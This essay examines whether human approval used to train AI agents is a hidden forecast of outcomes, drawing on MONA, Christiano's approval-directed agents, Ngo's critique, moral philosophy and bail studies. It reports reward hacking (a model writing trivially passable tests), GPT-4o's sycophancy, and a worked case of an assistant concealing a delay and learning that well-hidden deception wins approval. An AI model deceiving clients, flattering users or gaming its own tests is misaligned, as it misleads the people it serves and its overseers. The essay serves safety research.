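# Whether human approval of an action is a hidden prediction of its outcome

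## Training an AI on approval of its actions

Approval-based training methods teach an AI system how to act by having a person, the rater, immediately judge whether an action it has taken or proposes to take is good. Training then makes approved actions more likely and disapproved ones less likely. In the more familiar method, the score depends on the action's outcome. Some AI safety researchers favour approval because it doesn't reward the system for the later effects of its actions, so training doesn't push it towards long schemes to bring those effects about. Their argument assumes that judging an action is different from predicting its results. This assumption may not hold, because a person who calls an action bad may mean little more than that it will probably end badly.

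### Learning from scores

Both methods are forms of reinforcement learning. An agent (the system in training) takes an action, receives a number, and shifts towards actions that brought higher numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that can switch a heater on or off. It receives 1 point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds it has learned, from the points alone, to heat the room when it is cold and stop when it is warm.

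The number for a single step is the reward. Most tasks have many steps, and an action that scores well now can spoil the scores that follow, so reinforcement learning ordinarily aims at the return, which adds up the rewards from the present step onwards. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

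return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

At γ = 1 there is no discounting. At γ = 0 everything after the first term vanishes.

Nobody knows the return when the agent acts, because it depends on chance and on what the agent does next. The Q-value of an action is therefore the average return from taking that action now and acting in a specified way afterwards. If that way is the best one available, this is called the optimal Q-value.

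A small example shows how the four quantities fit together. An AI assistant handles a firm's correspondence, and the firm's work for one client is running late. In this week's email, the assistant can admit the delay or conceal it. The reward each week measures how content the client is. Admitting the delay earns 1 this week and 4 next week, when the client has rearranged their plans and calmed down. Concealing it earns 3 this week. Two outcomes are then equally likely next week. Either the team catches up unnoticed, for a reward of 4, or the client finds out and the assistant apologises, for a reward of −4, so next week's average reward after concealment is 0.

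| This week's email | Reward now | Average reward next week | Q-value at γ = 0.9 | Q-value at γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the delay | 1 | 4 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Conceals the delay | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 3 |

The honest email has the higher Q-value at γ = 0.9, but the concealing one does at γ = 0. The Q-value also depends on how the assistant acts later, which is why the words "in some specified way afterwards" matter. If the assistant would deny everything once caught, and so receive −8 instead of −4, the Q-value of concealment at γ = 0.9 would fall from 3.0 to 1.2, even though this week's email would be identical.

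### Scoring results and scoring actions

The rewards in the table score results, because they measure how the client feels once the email has arrived. Much of the training of chatbots looks different. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a plain account of it: the model receives a prompt and writes several responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. A common source for such ratings is a reward model, a second AI model that has learned from people's choices between pairs of responses. As Lambert explains, one prompt and one response usually make up the whole exercise, and the score lands on the response as a unit. Whatever the user does with the answer next day plays no part. (Engineers typically set γ to 1 here, which can mislead. It only spreads one score evenly over the words of one response, and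 reaches nothing beyond it.)

Training agents on long tasks makes the reward depend on results again. An agent might search the web, edit files and run programs for hours before anyone grades its work. Lambert describes the typical arrangement, in which a single reward at the end drives the update for the whole sequence. If the finished program works, training reinforces the steps that led to it, including any that a person watching would have stopped.

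In myopic training, by contrast, only the score for a step reinforces the action taken at that step, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, defines a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to. A whole email therefore counts as one action.

The last column of the table shows that shortening the horizon is not enough by itself, because an assistant that learns only from the client's contentment this week learns to conceal things. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up study, notes more generally that an agent with a short horizon can still stumble on bad strategies if they are rewarded immediately. So the score also has to change, from a measurement of the client's mood to a rater's judgment of the email. Proposals differ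 over what the rater should take into account. In Paul Christiano's version, set out in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest after long consideration. Farquhar and colleagues ask for "non-myopic approval", a score for the present step that includes the rater's estimate of how the action will help later.

Training on approval is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through behaviour its designers would not want. Some hacks take a single step, while others combine several steps that are each useless alone, and these are harder to spot. In one experiment in *MONA*, a language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program that must pass them. Farquhar and colleagues found that under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. The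 tests were correct as far as they went, but they made the next step too easy, and the reward from that step taught the model to write them.

Under myopic training, an easy test may still lead to a high score for the program, but that score no longer reinforces writing the test. Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher by setting that quantity directly. An ordinary agent has control incentives over the present state and reward and all later ones, while an agent trained under their scheme has them only over the present state and present scores.

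This claim is only about what training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may still pick up long-range aims from another part of its training and pursue them. A short horizon in training also does not imply short-sighted behaviour, since language models learn to predict one word at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs. An agent that learns only from what raters endorse will miss excellent strategies that no rater understands. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of the time in this way because they considered the risks it guards against still small.

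The present scores also reflect the rater's opinion, which an agent can influence within a single step. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that had been trained with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. The model became sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The update combined several changes, so the ratings were not solely to blame, but OpenAI thought they had probably made the problem worse. Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. The model needed no foresight to learn this behavior, so myopic training would not have prevented it.

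### The concealed delay

Suppose the assistant has drafted the concealing email, which tells the client that the work is proceeding as planned. A rater reads the draft before it goes out and marks it as bad.

The rater may have rejected the email because they thought the delay would probably come out, since clients talk to suppliers, and that the firm would then lose the account. If they had expected the delay to stay secret, they might have approved the email.

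Another rater might give the same mark without considering whether the deception will be discovered. The email deceives a client who is relying on it, and this rater considers that reason enough for the mark, even if the client never finds out and is no worse off.

A third rater has read hundreds of drafts this week. The phrasing of one resembles emails that were badly received before, or that a supervisor once crossed out, and the rater moves to reject it before thinking of a reason. The rater could no doubt give one if asked.

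All three raters label this email as bad in the training data, and nobody could tell from the label alone which rater gave it. It also makes no difference for this one email, because the assistant becomes less likely to write it in every case.

Suppose the first rater uses the table to calculate Q-values at γ = 0.9 and gives them as scores, 4.6 for the honest email and 3.0 for the concealing one. Myopic training on these scores favours the honest email, just as ordinary training at γ = 0.9 would. Although myopic training sets the discount factor to 0, next week's consequences still determine which email it favours, because the rater included them in the scores.

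Suppose the assistant now writes a smoother draft and attaches a plausible progress report, which lowers the first rater's estimate of the chance of discovery from one in two to one in ten. The rater's score for concealment rises to about 5.9, higher than the score for the honest email, so the rater approves. The rater prefers concealment whenever the estimated chance of discovery is below roughly 28 percent. An assistant trained on this rater's approval can learn that concealment is fine when it is done well. The second rater's verdict does not change, because a better-hidden deception is still a deception. The third rater's verdict depends on whether the new draft still looks like the old ones.

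The case for approval as a safety measure depends on whether approval is essentially a forecast, stated or not, of how the action will turn out. If it is, the rater's scores bring back the concern with long-run results that myopic training was meant to exclude, along with the rater's mistakes about the future. This still differs from training on outcomes, because even with the first rater, the assistant is rewarded for what the rater expected the client to do, not for what the client actually does next week. Safety researchers have disagreed about how much protection that difference provides. A rater who never looked ahead would avoid the problem but would have little to teach an agent whose work consists of plans.

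### When the rater is a model

The rater is now often an AI model. Lambert describes feedback from AI models as a default method in this kind of training. Price is a large part of the reason, since a single human preference costs about a dollar or more and one from an AI model costs less than a cent. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses two common kinds of AI rater to predict which of two websites people will prefer: an off-the-shelf language model that follows instructions, and a reward model trained on people's past choices. Both are evaluated by their agreement with human verdicts.

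Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the company still engages workers for "preference selection", among other tasks, and Lambert doubts that AI feedback will ever replace human data entirely. Even when a model gives every score in a training run, its standard usually comes from human judgments, either as examples it learned from or as written principles it applies.

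An AI rater of this kind predicts a person's verdict. Using one doesn't settle whether that verdict was itself a prediction about the client and the delay. If anything, it makes the question harder, because the labels from the three raters above are identical negative marks for the concealing email, and the model has to generalize from them to the smoother draft, on which the raters would have disagreed.

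One remedy is to keep raters' reasons along with their labels. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) trains AI judges on examples that contain two responses, a label for the better one, and a person's explanation of the choice in a sentence or two. For the concealing email, such an explanation would distinguish the first rater from the second if each gave their actual reason, but the third rater could give either reason.

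## Four things "approval is a forecast" could mean

People who call approval a forecast may have any of four claims in mind:

1. While judging, the rater forms a belief about how the action will turn out, and the verdict depends on that belief (the forecasting claim).
2. The results of earlier actions shaped the rater's reaction, but the rater predicts nothing now (the habit claim).
3. The rater's verdicts match those of someone who maximises expected value, given a suitable choice of what to value (the as-if claim).
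4. Knowing the verdict helps an observer predict what will happen after the action, whatever led the rater to it (the information claim).

The forecasting and habit claims are about how a rater reaches a verdict. The as-if claim is only about which verdicts the rater gives, and the information claim is about how well those verdicts correlate with later events. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

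### Forecasts and habits

One way to test the forecasting claim is to change what the rater expects without changing the action. If both raters learn that the client has no contact with the firm's suppliers and that the team will finish the work tomorrow, the rater who expected the delay to come out should now approve the email concealing it, while the rater who objects to deceiving clients should still reject it.

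The email has to stay the same. Attaching a misleading progress report made discovery less likely but also deceived the client a second time, so a rater might have responded to either change. The new information given to the rater must also concern only the email's results. If the rater learned that this client had asked not to hear about short delays, the email might no longer count as a deception, and a rater with a rule against deception could approve it without forecasting anything.

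Asking raters what they expect to happen is a weaker test, because they may report a belief that played no part in their verdict. Someone who rejected the email on principle may well also believe that the client would have found out.

The rater who dislikes the phrasing may not be predicting anything. Suppose several emails containing the words "proceeding as planned" preceded lost accounts last spring, and the phrase alone now puts this rater off. Learning that the new client is unusually forgiving would change a forecaster's verdict at once, but it would have little effect on this rater, whose reaction will fade only after a number of such emails have gone well. If the verdict is a habit, then, it should respond slowly to news about the present case, and a rater with a different past should react differently.

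Reinforcement learning can leave an agent in a similar position, with a learned Q-value for an action but no representation of the client behind it. Neuroscientists have looked for this kind of habit-based value in the brain. Whether such a number is a forecast is partly a matter of definition. It summarises how things went on average but contains no belief about the chances of discovery this time, so news about the client would not change it.

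The habit also has to be based on past outcomes. If the rater dislikes the phrase because a supervisor used to cross it out, the habit came from earlier approval judgments, and it is based on outcomes only if the supervisor's judgments were.

Habit is not necessarily a worse guide than deliberate prediction. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on artificial intelligence and judicial decisions, notes that "fast and frugal" rules of thumb can be surprisingly accurate, but it also discusses findings that judges pick up irrelevant signals when they rely on intuition.

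### Rewriting a rule as a ranking of outcomes

Philosophers have a technique, called consequentializing, that can make even the rater who rejects every deception, whatever its results, look like a maximiser. Without it, this rater would seem to be a clear counterexample to the as-if claim. The technique starts from act-consequentialism, the theory that an act is right when no available alternative has a higher-ranking outcome. The theory does not specify how to rank outcomes, so philosophers can consequentialize a rival theory by finding a ranking that makes act-consequentialism give the same or nearly the same verdicts.

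The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of a religious theory on which acts are right when they accord with God's will, and God wills that people keep the Ten Commandments. Its consequentialist counterpart ranks outcomes in which the agent keeps the commandments above those in which the agent breaks one. Lying is wrong on the religious theory because God wills that people not lie, and on the counterpart because an outcome in which the agent lies ranks below one in which they do not.

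This depends on defining an outcome broadly, as everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, including the act itself. Classical utilitarians cared only about pleasure and pain, so they could consider just what an act causes. On the broad definition, an outcome may rank low simply because someone lied in it, even if the lie did no harm. The dispute over approval concerns outcomes in the narrower sense of what happens after the action. In that sense, an outcome can't rank low simply because someone lied, since a harmless lie and a harmless truth could have the same outcome.

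The email example shows how little it takes. At γ = 0.9 the concealing email is worth at most 6.6, if discovery is impossible, against 4.6 for the honest one. Now subtract 3 points from every outcome in which the assistant has deceived the client. Concealment is worth at most 3.6, so honesty wins at every probability of discovery. The rater who objects to deception now matches a maximiser of expected value. The probability of discovery still appears in the formula, but no value it could take would change the verdict. (A penalty of 1 point would give a different rater, one who dislikes deception but accepts it when the chance of discovery is below about 14 percent.)

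A fixed penalty does not reproduce every rule. The encyclopedia describes a case in which Abe could stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking one of his own. If broken promises are simply bad, two are worse than one, and Abe should break his. Many people think he should keep it. Consequentializers therefore let the ranking depend on who is acting. *Consequentializing Constraints* (Portmore 2021) gives each person the aim of minimising their own broken promises and ranks that above minimising everyone's. Even this may not be enough. A reader's comment on Portmore's shorter essay, *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, raised the case of someone who must murder one person now to avoid murdering five later. All six murders would be the agent's own, so to forbid the first one, the ranking would also have to depend on when the agent acts.

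Philosophers defend consequentializing for different reasons. Amartya Sen and Douglas Portmore want to keep what they find compelling in act-consequentialism while avoiding the conclusions that make utilitarianism hard to accept, such as permission to kill an innocent person for a slight gain in total pleasure. Jamie Dreier and Jennie Louise argue that two theories with the same verdicts in every possible case are one theory in two notations, much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are one temperature. Seth Lazar's motive is practical, since putting a rule-based theory in consequentialist form lets philosophers apply decision theory to it. Decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, works on ranked outcomes.

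Lazar's project brings out a kind of uncertainty that is easy to confuse with a forecast. A rater with a rule against deception may not know whether an email is deceptive, perhaps because nobody has checked how late the work is. The rater then has to estimate the probability that the email is deceptive, and the verdict may depend on that estimate. But the estimate is about what the assistant is doing, not what will happen as a result.

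Some critics deny that the technique always works. Campbell Brown points to moral theories that allow dilemmas in which every available act is wrong. An ordinary ranking cannot reproduce these, because at least one outcome always has nothing ranked above it. Martin Peterson replies that a ranking could run in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, but Brown does not accept circular rankings. We could test the as-if claim by looking for verdicts that no ranking could produce. For example, a rater might hold that the honest email, the concealing email and silence are all forbidden. But if approval means only that a draft meets some fixed standard, rejecting all three is consistent with a ranking.

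Other critics accept that the verdicts match but object to the explanation. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross thought that broken promises are bad because breaking a promise is wrong, so a theory that derives the wrongness from the badness reverses the explanation. Christopher Howard considers someone who refuses to kill one stranger, although the mafia will kill five others as a result. He argues that the consequentialist version replaces a natural reason for refusing, the value of the stranger's life, with a self-indulgent preference for clean hands. Portmore answers that respect for the potential victim can explain why the agent ought to prefer the outcome without the killing. One philosopher who discussed this view with Portmore replied that it "just mimics deontology", the family of theories that includes rules of this kind.

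Hurley argues in *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes* that the consequentialist account starts from a confusion. A person deciding whether to keep a promise looks for reasons to keep it. The account replaces these with reasons to bring it about that the person keeps it, which could include reasons for self-deception. Hurley also discusses Derek Parfit's example of a vicious gangster and a virtuous person who each pay for a coffee. Both do the right thing, and an observer who saw only the payment could not tell their reasons apart.

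Consequentializing a rater's judgments works whether or not the rater makes predictions, so its success is no evidence that the rater makes any. Act-consequentialism may be the true account of why deception is wrong even if no rater has ever thought about outcomes. The redescription can also be reversed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one can "Kantianize" utilitarianism by stipulating that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximises pleasure. If consequentializing showed that rule-followers are secretly forecasting, Kantianizing would show that utilitarians are secretly acting out of respect for humanity. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele, who consequentialize for practical purposes, accept that the new version may misrepresent the original theory's explanation of its verdicts. The same caution applies to mathematical conversions between approval and reward,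 such as one by the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

### Verdicts that carry information

The information claim depends on what actually happens, so it has nothing to do with redescription. Suppose the assistant writes 100 emails, of which 20 are deceptive. If all of them were sent, clients would discover half of the deceptions and leave, and 4 of the 80 honest emails would also lose a client. A rater rejects exactly the deceptive emails, without ever having thought about clients leaving. Half of the rejected emails would lose a client, compared with 5 percent of the approved ones, so the rater's marks help predict which clients would leave.

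A rater can also forecast outcomes without providing any information about them. Suppose a rater wrongly believes that clients always leave when they hear bad news. This rater will think carefully about the consequences of honest emails and reject them, but the verdicts may be useless for predicting which clients leave. The forecasting claim would then be true of this rater even though the information claim is false.

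Whether verdicts carry information about outcomes also depends on which emails the assistant sends. If it learns to deceive so skilfully that clients discover only one of the 20 deceptions, then 5 percent of the deceptive emails lose a client, the same share as for the honest ones. The rule-follower's marks have not changed, but they no longer help predict which clients will leave.

A direct test of the information claim would compare what happens after approved and rejected emails, but the firm doesn't send the rejected ones. To make the comparison, it would have to send some of them anyway or find another way to learn how clients would have reacted. Economists who study judges face the same problem.

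### Three refusals

Suppose there were no such difficulty, and researchers had a complete record of a rater's verdicts. They would still have trouble separating what the rater believes from what the rater values. Let concealment be worth 1 if it succeeds, and let it cost *k* if it fails. A forecasting rater who puts the chance of success at *p* approves if

*p* − (1 − *p*)*k* > 0,

which is the same as requiring *p* to be greater than *k*/(1 + *k*).

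Rater A thinks concealment has a 90 percent chance of success but considers failure ten times as bad as success is good. Rater B considers failure only twice as bad but thinks the chance of success is only 60 percent. Rater C never approves a deception. All three refuse to approve the concealment. The table shows the expected value in brackets, and whether each rater still refuses after learning from a source they trust that the chance of success is really 80 or 99 percent.

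| Rater | Own estimate of success | Cost of failure | Verdict on own estimate | Verdict at 80% | Verdict at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | Refuses (−0.1) | Refuses (−1.2) | Approves (0.89) |
| B | 60% | 2 | Refuses (−0.2) | Approves (0.4) | Approves (0.97) |
| C | None needed | None needed | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

A is more optimistic than B but harder to persuade, because A needs a chance of success above 91 percent and B needs only 67 percent. The original refusals don't show this, because a forecaster's refusal implies only that *k* is at least *p*/(1 − *p*), which is true for infinitely many combinations of belief and value. For example, a rater who weighs success and failure equally would also refuse if they thought concealment was more likely to fail than to succeed.

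The additional questions separate the raters only if they are well chosen. At an 80 percent chance of success, A still looks like a rule-follower. A approves at 99 percent, but a forecaster who set the penalty for failure at 1,000 would refuse until the chance passed 99.9 percent. In principle, making success certain would settle the matter, since the expected value is then 1 whatever *k* is and every rater who fits the formula approves, but raters may not believe that anything is certain. A philosopher could also still describe C as a maximiser by counting the deception itself as part of the outcome, with a large enough penalty.

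### How far behaviour can reveal values

The additional questions also rely on the assumption that A and B accept the new probability and then approve exactly when the expected value is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that without some such assumption, even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour does not determine their values.

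They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes someone's behaviour and infers the rewards they are pursuing. They divide the person into a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns that function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality, which for a rater would include any mistaken forecasts.

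Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given the right planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question, so it fits every reward function. More observations would not help identify the person's reward function, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. An AI system acting on the person's behalf could therefore do badly. Whatever it does, its shortfall from the best course would be at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

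Scientists choosing among explanations normally prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the person values nothing, and the planner would produce the same behaviour whatever they valued. In another, the reward is 1 for whichever action the person takes and 0 for all others, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This second explanation is close to consequentializing, because it treats the choice itself as what the person values and so fits any choice.

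Any sensible explanation also has an about equally simple counterpart that reverses both the values and the planner. For example, a rater might reject the concealing email because they value honesty and choose well, but the same verdict fits a rater who values deception and always makes the choice that serves it worst.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that explanations people would find reasonable are more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a reasonable explanation needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation of their behavior would have to include how large the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

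People still routinely attribute values and mistakes to each other, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have derived from observed behaviour alone. We can therefore know a good deal about raters despite the result, but any claim to know whether they forecast has to include an assumption about how they think. This is true even if raters explain their judgements in writing, because explanations are also behaviour, and using them means assuming that people know why they judged as they did and report it honestly.

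### Bail decisions as predictions

For some decisions, the law supplies part of the missing assumption. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The law directs judges to base this decision on what the defendant would do if released, and in New York only on the risk that they would fail to appear in court. Guilt is not supposed to matter. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) chose bail for this reason in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Sentencing would not have been suitable because, as *Man and machine* also notes, it involves retribution and deterrence. A judge who sentences a low-risk offender harshly may therefore have judged the risk correctly.

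Kleinberg and colleagues had records of 758,027 defendants subject to bail decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on part of these data to predict who would fail to appear in court. Judges had released 48.5 percent of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear.

This could mean that the judges underestimated the risk, or that they saw it clearly and thought jail was bad enough to justify taking it. The same ambiguity arises with raters A and B. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed it by comparing judges. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. If judges jail people in order of risk, a strict judge should jail everyone a lenient judge would, plus the riskiest of the people the lenient judge would release.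 A difference in values alone should change only the level of risk at which a judge jails someone.

The judges did not behave this way. Kleinberg and colleagues sorted them into fifths by leniency. The second most lenient fifth jailed more people than the most lenient fifth. All the additional people could have come from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only about a third did. Overall, stricter judges had a jailing rate 13 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth and reduced failures to appear by 18.7 percent. If they had jailed defendants in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by raising the rate only 6.3 points.

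Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, and its results bear on the information claim. They ranked defendants by how likely a judge was to release them and simulated releasing people in that order. This "predicted judge" did much better than the real judges. When judges departed from their usual pattern, they were apparently responding more to noise, perhaps their own mood or the defendant's appearance, than to useful facts missing from the records. So their usual pattern carried more information about outcomes than their individual decisions did. An AI model that imitates human raters could conceivably have the same advantage over them.

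In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) worked out what a researcher has to assume before calling a decision a prediction mistake. In an earlier and fuller draft, Rambachan (2022) points out that the pooled comparison by Kleinberg and colleagues requires judges to weigh errors the same way, for every type of defendant, and to have equally good private information. Rambachan tests each judge separately and replaces these requirements with two others.

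One assumption is that some facts about defendants affect only the judge's estimate of risk, which economists call an exclusion restriction. For example, a judge may be more lenient towards young defendants because they are young, but a history of missed court dates must matter only as evidence that the defendant will miss another. Without any such restriction, a researcher could account for almost any pattern of decisions by giving the judge a different tolerance of risk for every type of defendant, and the resulting description would be about as uninformative as a consequentialized rule.

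The other requirement is a limit on how many of the jailed defendants would have failed to appear if released. Without one, researchers can't rule out that the judge had perfect insight and jailed exactly the people who would have failed to appear. The random assignment of cases to judges provides a limit. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, of whom 6 fail to appear, and a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 similar defendants, of whom 9 fail to appear. Even if all 10 people jailed by the lenient judge would have failed to appear, the total would be only 19 in 100. Subtracting the 6 whom the strict judge released leaves at most 13 of that judge's 40 jailed defendants, or 32.5 percent, who would have failed to appear.

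Now suppose the strict judge also releases a group with a different record, and 40 percent of them fail to appear. If the difference in record matters only as evidence of risk, the judge has ranked the two groups wrongly. Releasing more people from the safer group and fewer from the riskier one would be an improvement, however much the judge dislikes absconding or jail. Rambachan proves that, for a broad class of preferences, a judge who misranks groups in this way must have mistaken beliefs, while some set of values and accurate beliefs could explain the decisions of a judge who does not.

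Rambachan applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. After a correction for the number of tests, between five and eight judges failed, depending on whether their preferences could vary with the defendant's race, age or type of charge. Their decisions suggest that they underreacted to the evidence, treating predictably safe and predictably risky defendants as more alike than they were.

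The test checks accurate beliefs and the exclusion restriction together, so a judge who forecasts well might still fail by caring about something that Rambachan assumed was only evidence. A judge who forecast nothing and jailed everyone facing a certain charge might fail too. Passing doesn't show that a judge forecasts, since a simple rule can happen to rank defendants correctly. The premise that bail decisions are predictions comes from the law.

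No such law binds raters, so someone who decides whether the concealing email is a good response is closer to a sentencing judge, and may weigh the client's right to the truth as well as the chance of losing the account. To test approvals as Rambachan tested bail decisions, a company could tell its raters to consider only whether the client will leave, assign drafts to them at random, and send enough of the drafts to learn how clients react. A rater who kept rejecting well-hidden deceptions might then fail the test, either because they overestimated the chance of discovery or because they refused to follow the instruction.

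## The argument that useful approval must predict results

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014 as an alternative to AI systems that pursue goals. His essay on Arbital describes an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each available action on a scale from 0 to 1 if Hugh had a few hours to think about it. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Arthur mostly predicts Hugh's ratings instead of asking for them, Hugh can oversee many Arthurs at once.

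Because the rating is hypothetical, Arthur can predict what Hugh would say if he had far more time, computing power and help than he really has. Hugh could even rate the steps of Arthur's thinking, such as which lines of play a chess program explores, instead of just the final move. Christiano thought that a system making billions of such small decisions could be much smarter than Hugh. Without the extra resources or the ratings of individual steps, Arthur can do no better than the less able of the two, because he acts only on what looks good to both and so won't play a brilliant move that Hugh would mistake for a blunder.

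Christiano also expected mistakes to do less harm. If designers give a capable agent a slightly wrong goal, the agent has a reason to pursue it against their wishes and to hide the problem. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes careless. Someone would soon notice, unless Hugh had approved of actions that concealed the mistake. If Arthur turns out to be smarter than anyone expected, some of that intelligence is wasted, which the designers can correct by trial and error.

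Hugh can still consider results. Christiano tells him to rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences. The rating scale must also account for risk. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur drives. This scale gives a fatal crossing the same 0 as an unnecessary stop. Christiano suggests that Hugh rate actions by what was best given what Arthur knew, and also penalise a fatal crossing much more than needless caution. If stopping at a sound bridge earned 0.995 instead of 0, Arthur would stop.

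The forecasting claim is therefore true of Hugh by design. Christiano's case for safety was that Arthur doesn't scheme to get better ratings later, and that small errors in the ratings stay small. He was cautiously optimistic that such an agent could be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer, but he listed this as an open concern.

### Ngo's four premises

Richard Ngo was less optimistic. In 2020, when several proposals for safe AI relied on myopic training, he argued that it would cost a great deal and bring no clear safety benefit. His argument has four premises:

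1. To do long tasks well, an agent needs feedback that reflects the distant effects of its actions.
2. In myopic training, later scores do not reinforce earlier actions, so they cannot provide this feedback.
3. The rater therefore has to predict the distant effects and include them in the score for the present action.
4. Predictions good enough to train a capable agent bring back the incentives that myopic training was supposed to remove.

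One of Ngo's examples is an email whose effect the supervisor cannot judge. In ordinary training, the supervisor can give the email a 0 and score the agent when the reply arrives. The algorithm then assigns credit or blame to the email. In myopic training, the supervisor has to score the email before the reply arrives.

Having to judge each action before seeing its result can be a severe handicap. DeepMind could train AlphaGo, its Go program, with a simple score for winning. Ngo thinks the developers would have taken years or decades longer if they had first needed to understand the merits of each move. A win is easy to recognise, but it may take a better player than the program to judge a move in the middle of a game. Ngo concludes that the supervisor in myopic training must be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin.

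Ngo accepts some exceptions. Nobody can wait decades to score a plan that takes decades, so training an agent to make such plans requires forecasts under any method. The argument is also weaker for agents that only propose ideas, such as scientific theories, and for feedback on whether an agent's thoughts are manipulative. A rater could also wait for the results before approving, which removes much of the disadvantage but gives the agent more opportunity to influence the rater's judgment.

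Informative feedback doesn't necessarily require a rater who predicts. Feedback can also reflect an action's distant effects because the rater has well-trained habits or follows a good rule, as did the rater who rejected every deceptive email. Ngo has to assume that rules and habits are not enough for the tasks people most want capable agents to do. He argues for this, but it's a claim about those tasks and about people, and it doesn't follow from the mathematics of myopic training.

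### Converting approval into reward

Ngo compares two agents to support the claim that the old incentives return. One learns by ordinary reinforcement learning from a reward function R. The other learns myopically, and its rater scores each action by its optimal Q-value under R. As with the emails, the same behaviour is best under both kinds of training. Both agents also benefit from planning, because working out where each action leads helps an agent pick the one with the highest Q-value.

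The comparison also works in the other direction. Let M(s, a) be the approval a rater gives to action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Ngo converts approval into reward with

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over every action a′ available in s′. Suppose the rater gives an action 0.8, the best action in the next situation would get 0.5, and γ is 0.9. The converted reward is 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35. An agent that maximises return receives 0.35 now and can expect a further 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 from the next situation onwards, for a total of 0.8, which is the original approval.

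The 0.45 is made up of later converted rewards. Suppose the action rated 0.5 leads to a situation where the best approval is 0.6. Its converted reward is 0.5 − 0.54 = −0.04. The return from the start is then 0.35 − 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.81 × 0.6, which is again 0.8. At each step the formula subtracts the discounted approval of the best next action, and the agent recovers that amount in later rewards if it keeps taking the most approved actions.

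The formula is the definition of an optimal Q-value, rearranged to give the reward. An optimal Q-value equals the immediate reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next situation. Ngo puts M in place of Q and solves for R, so the conversion works for every approval function. (Finding the maximum can be hard when there are too many actions to check, but Ngo expects that a close approximation would usually be possible.)

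The conversion works even for a rater who never forecasts. Suppose the rater with a rule against deception scores every honest email 1 and every deceptive one 0, and the assistant can always write an honest email next week. At γ = 0.9, the converted reward is 0.1 for honesty and −0.9 for deception. An assistant that is always honest gets 0.1 each week, for a discounted total of 1. If it deceives once and is honest afterwards, the total is −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0. These totals equal the rater's original scores, and the calculation doesn't use the clients' reactions.

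Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who commented on Ngo's argument, made a similar objection. In his example, each action in each situation gets a random score between 0 and 1, and the agent always chooses the action with the highest score. Ngo's formula converts these scores into a reward function that the agent maximises. Many reward functions make it worthwhile to gain power, because power helps with most goals, but an agent that acts at random is very unlikely to take over the world. As Turner put it, most reward functions have optimal policies that seek power, and every policy is optimal for some reward function, but most policies do not seek power. Anyone who argues that approval is dangerous therefore has to address how raters decide what to approve.

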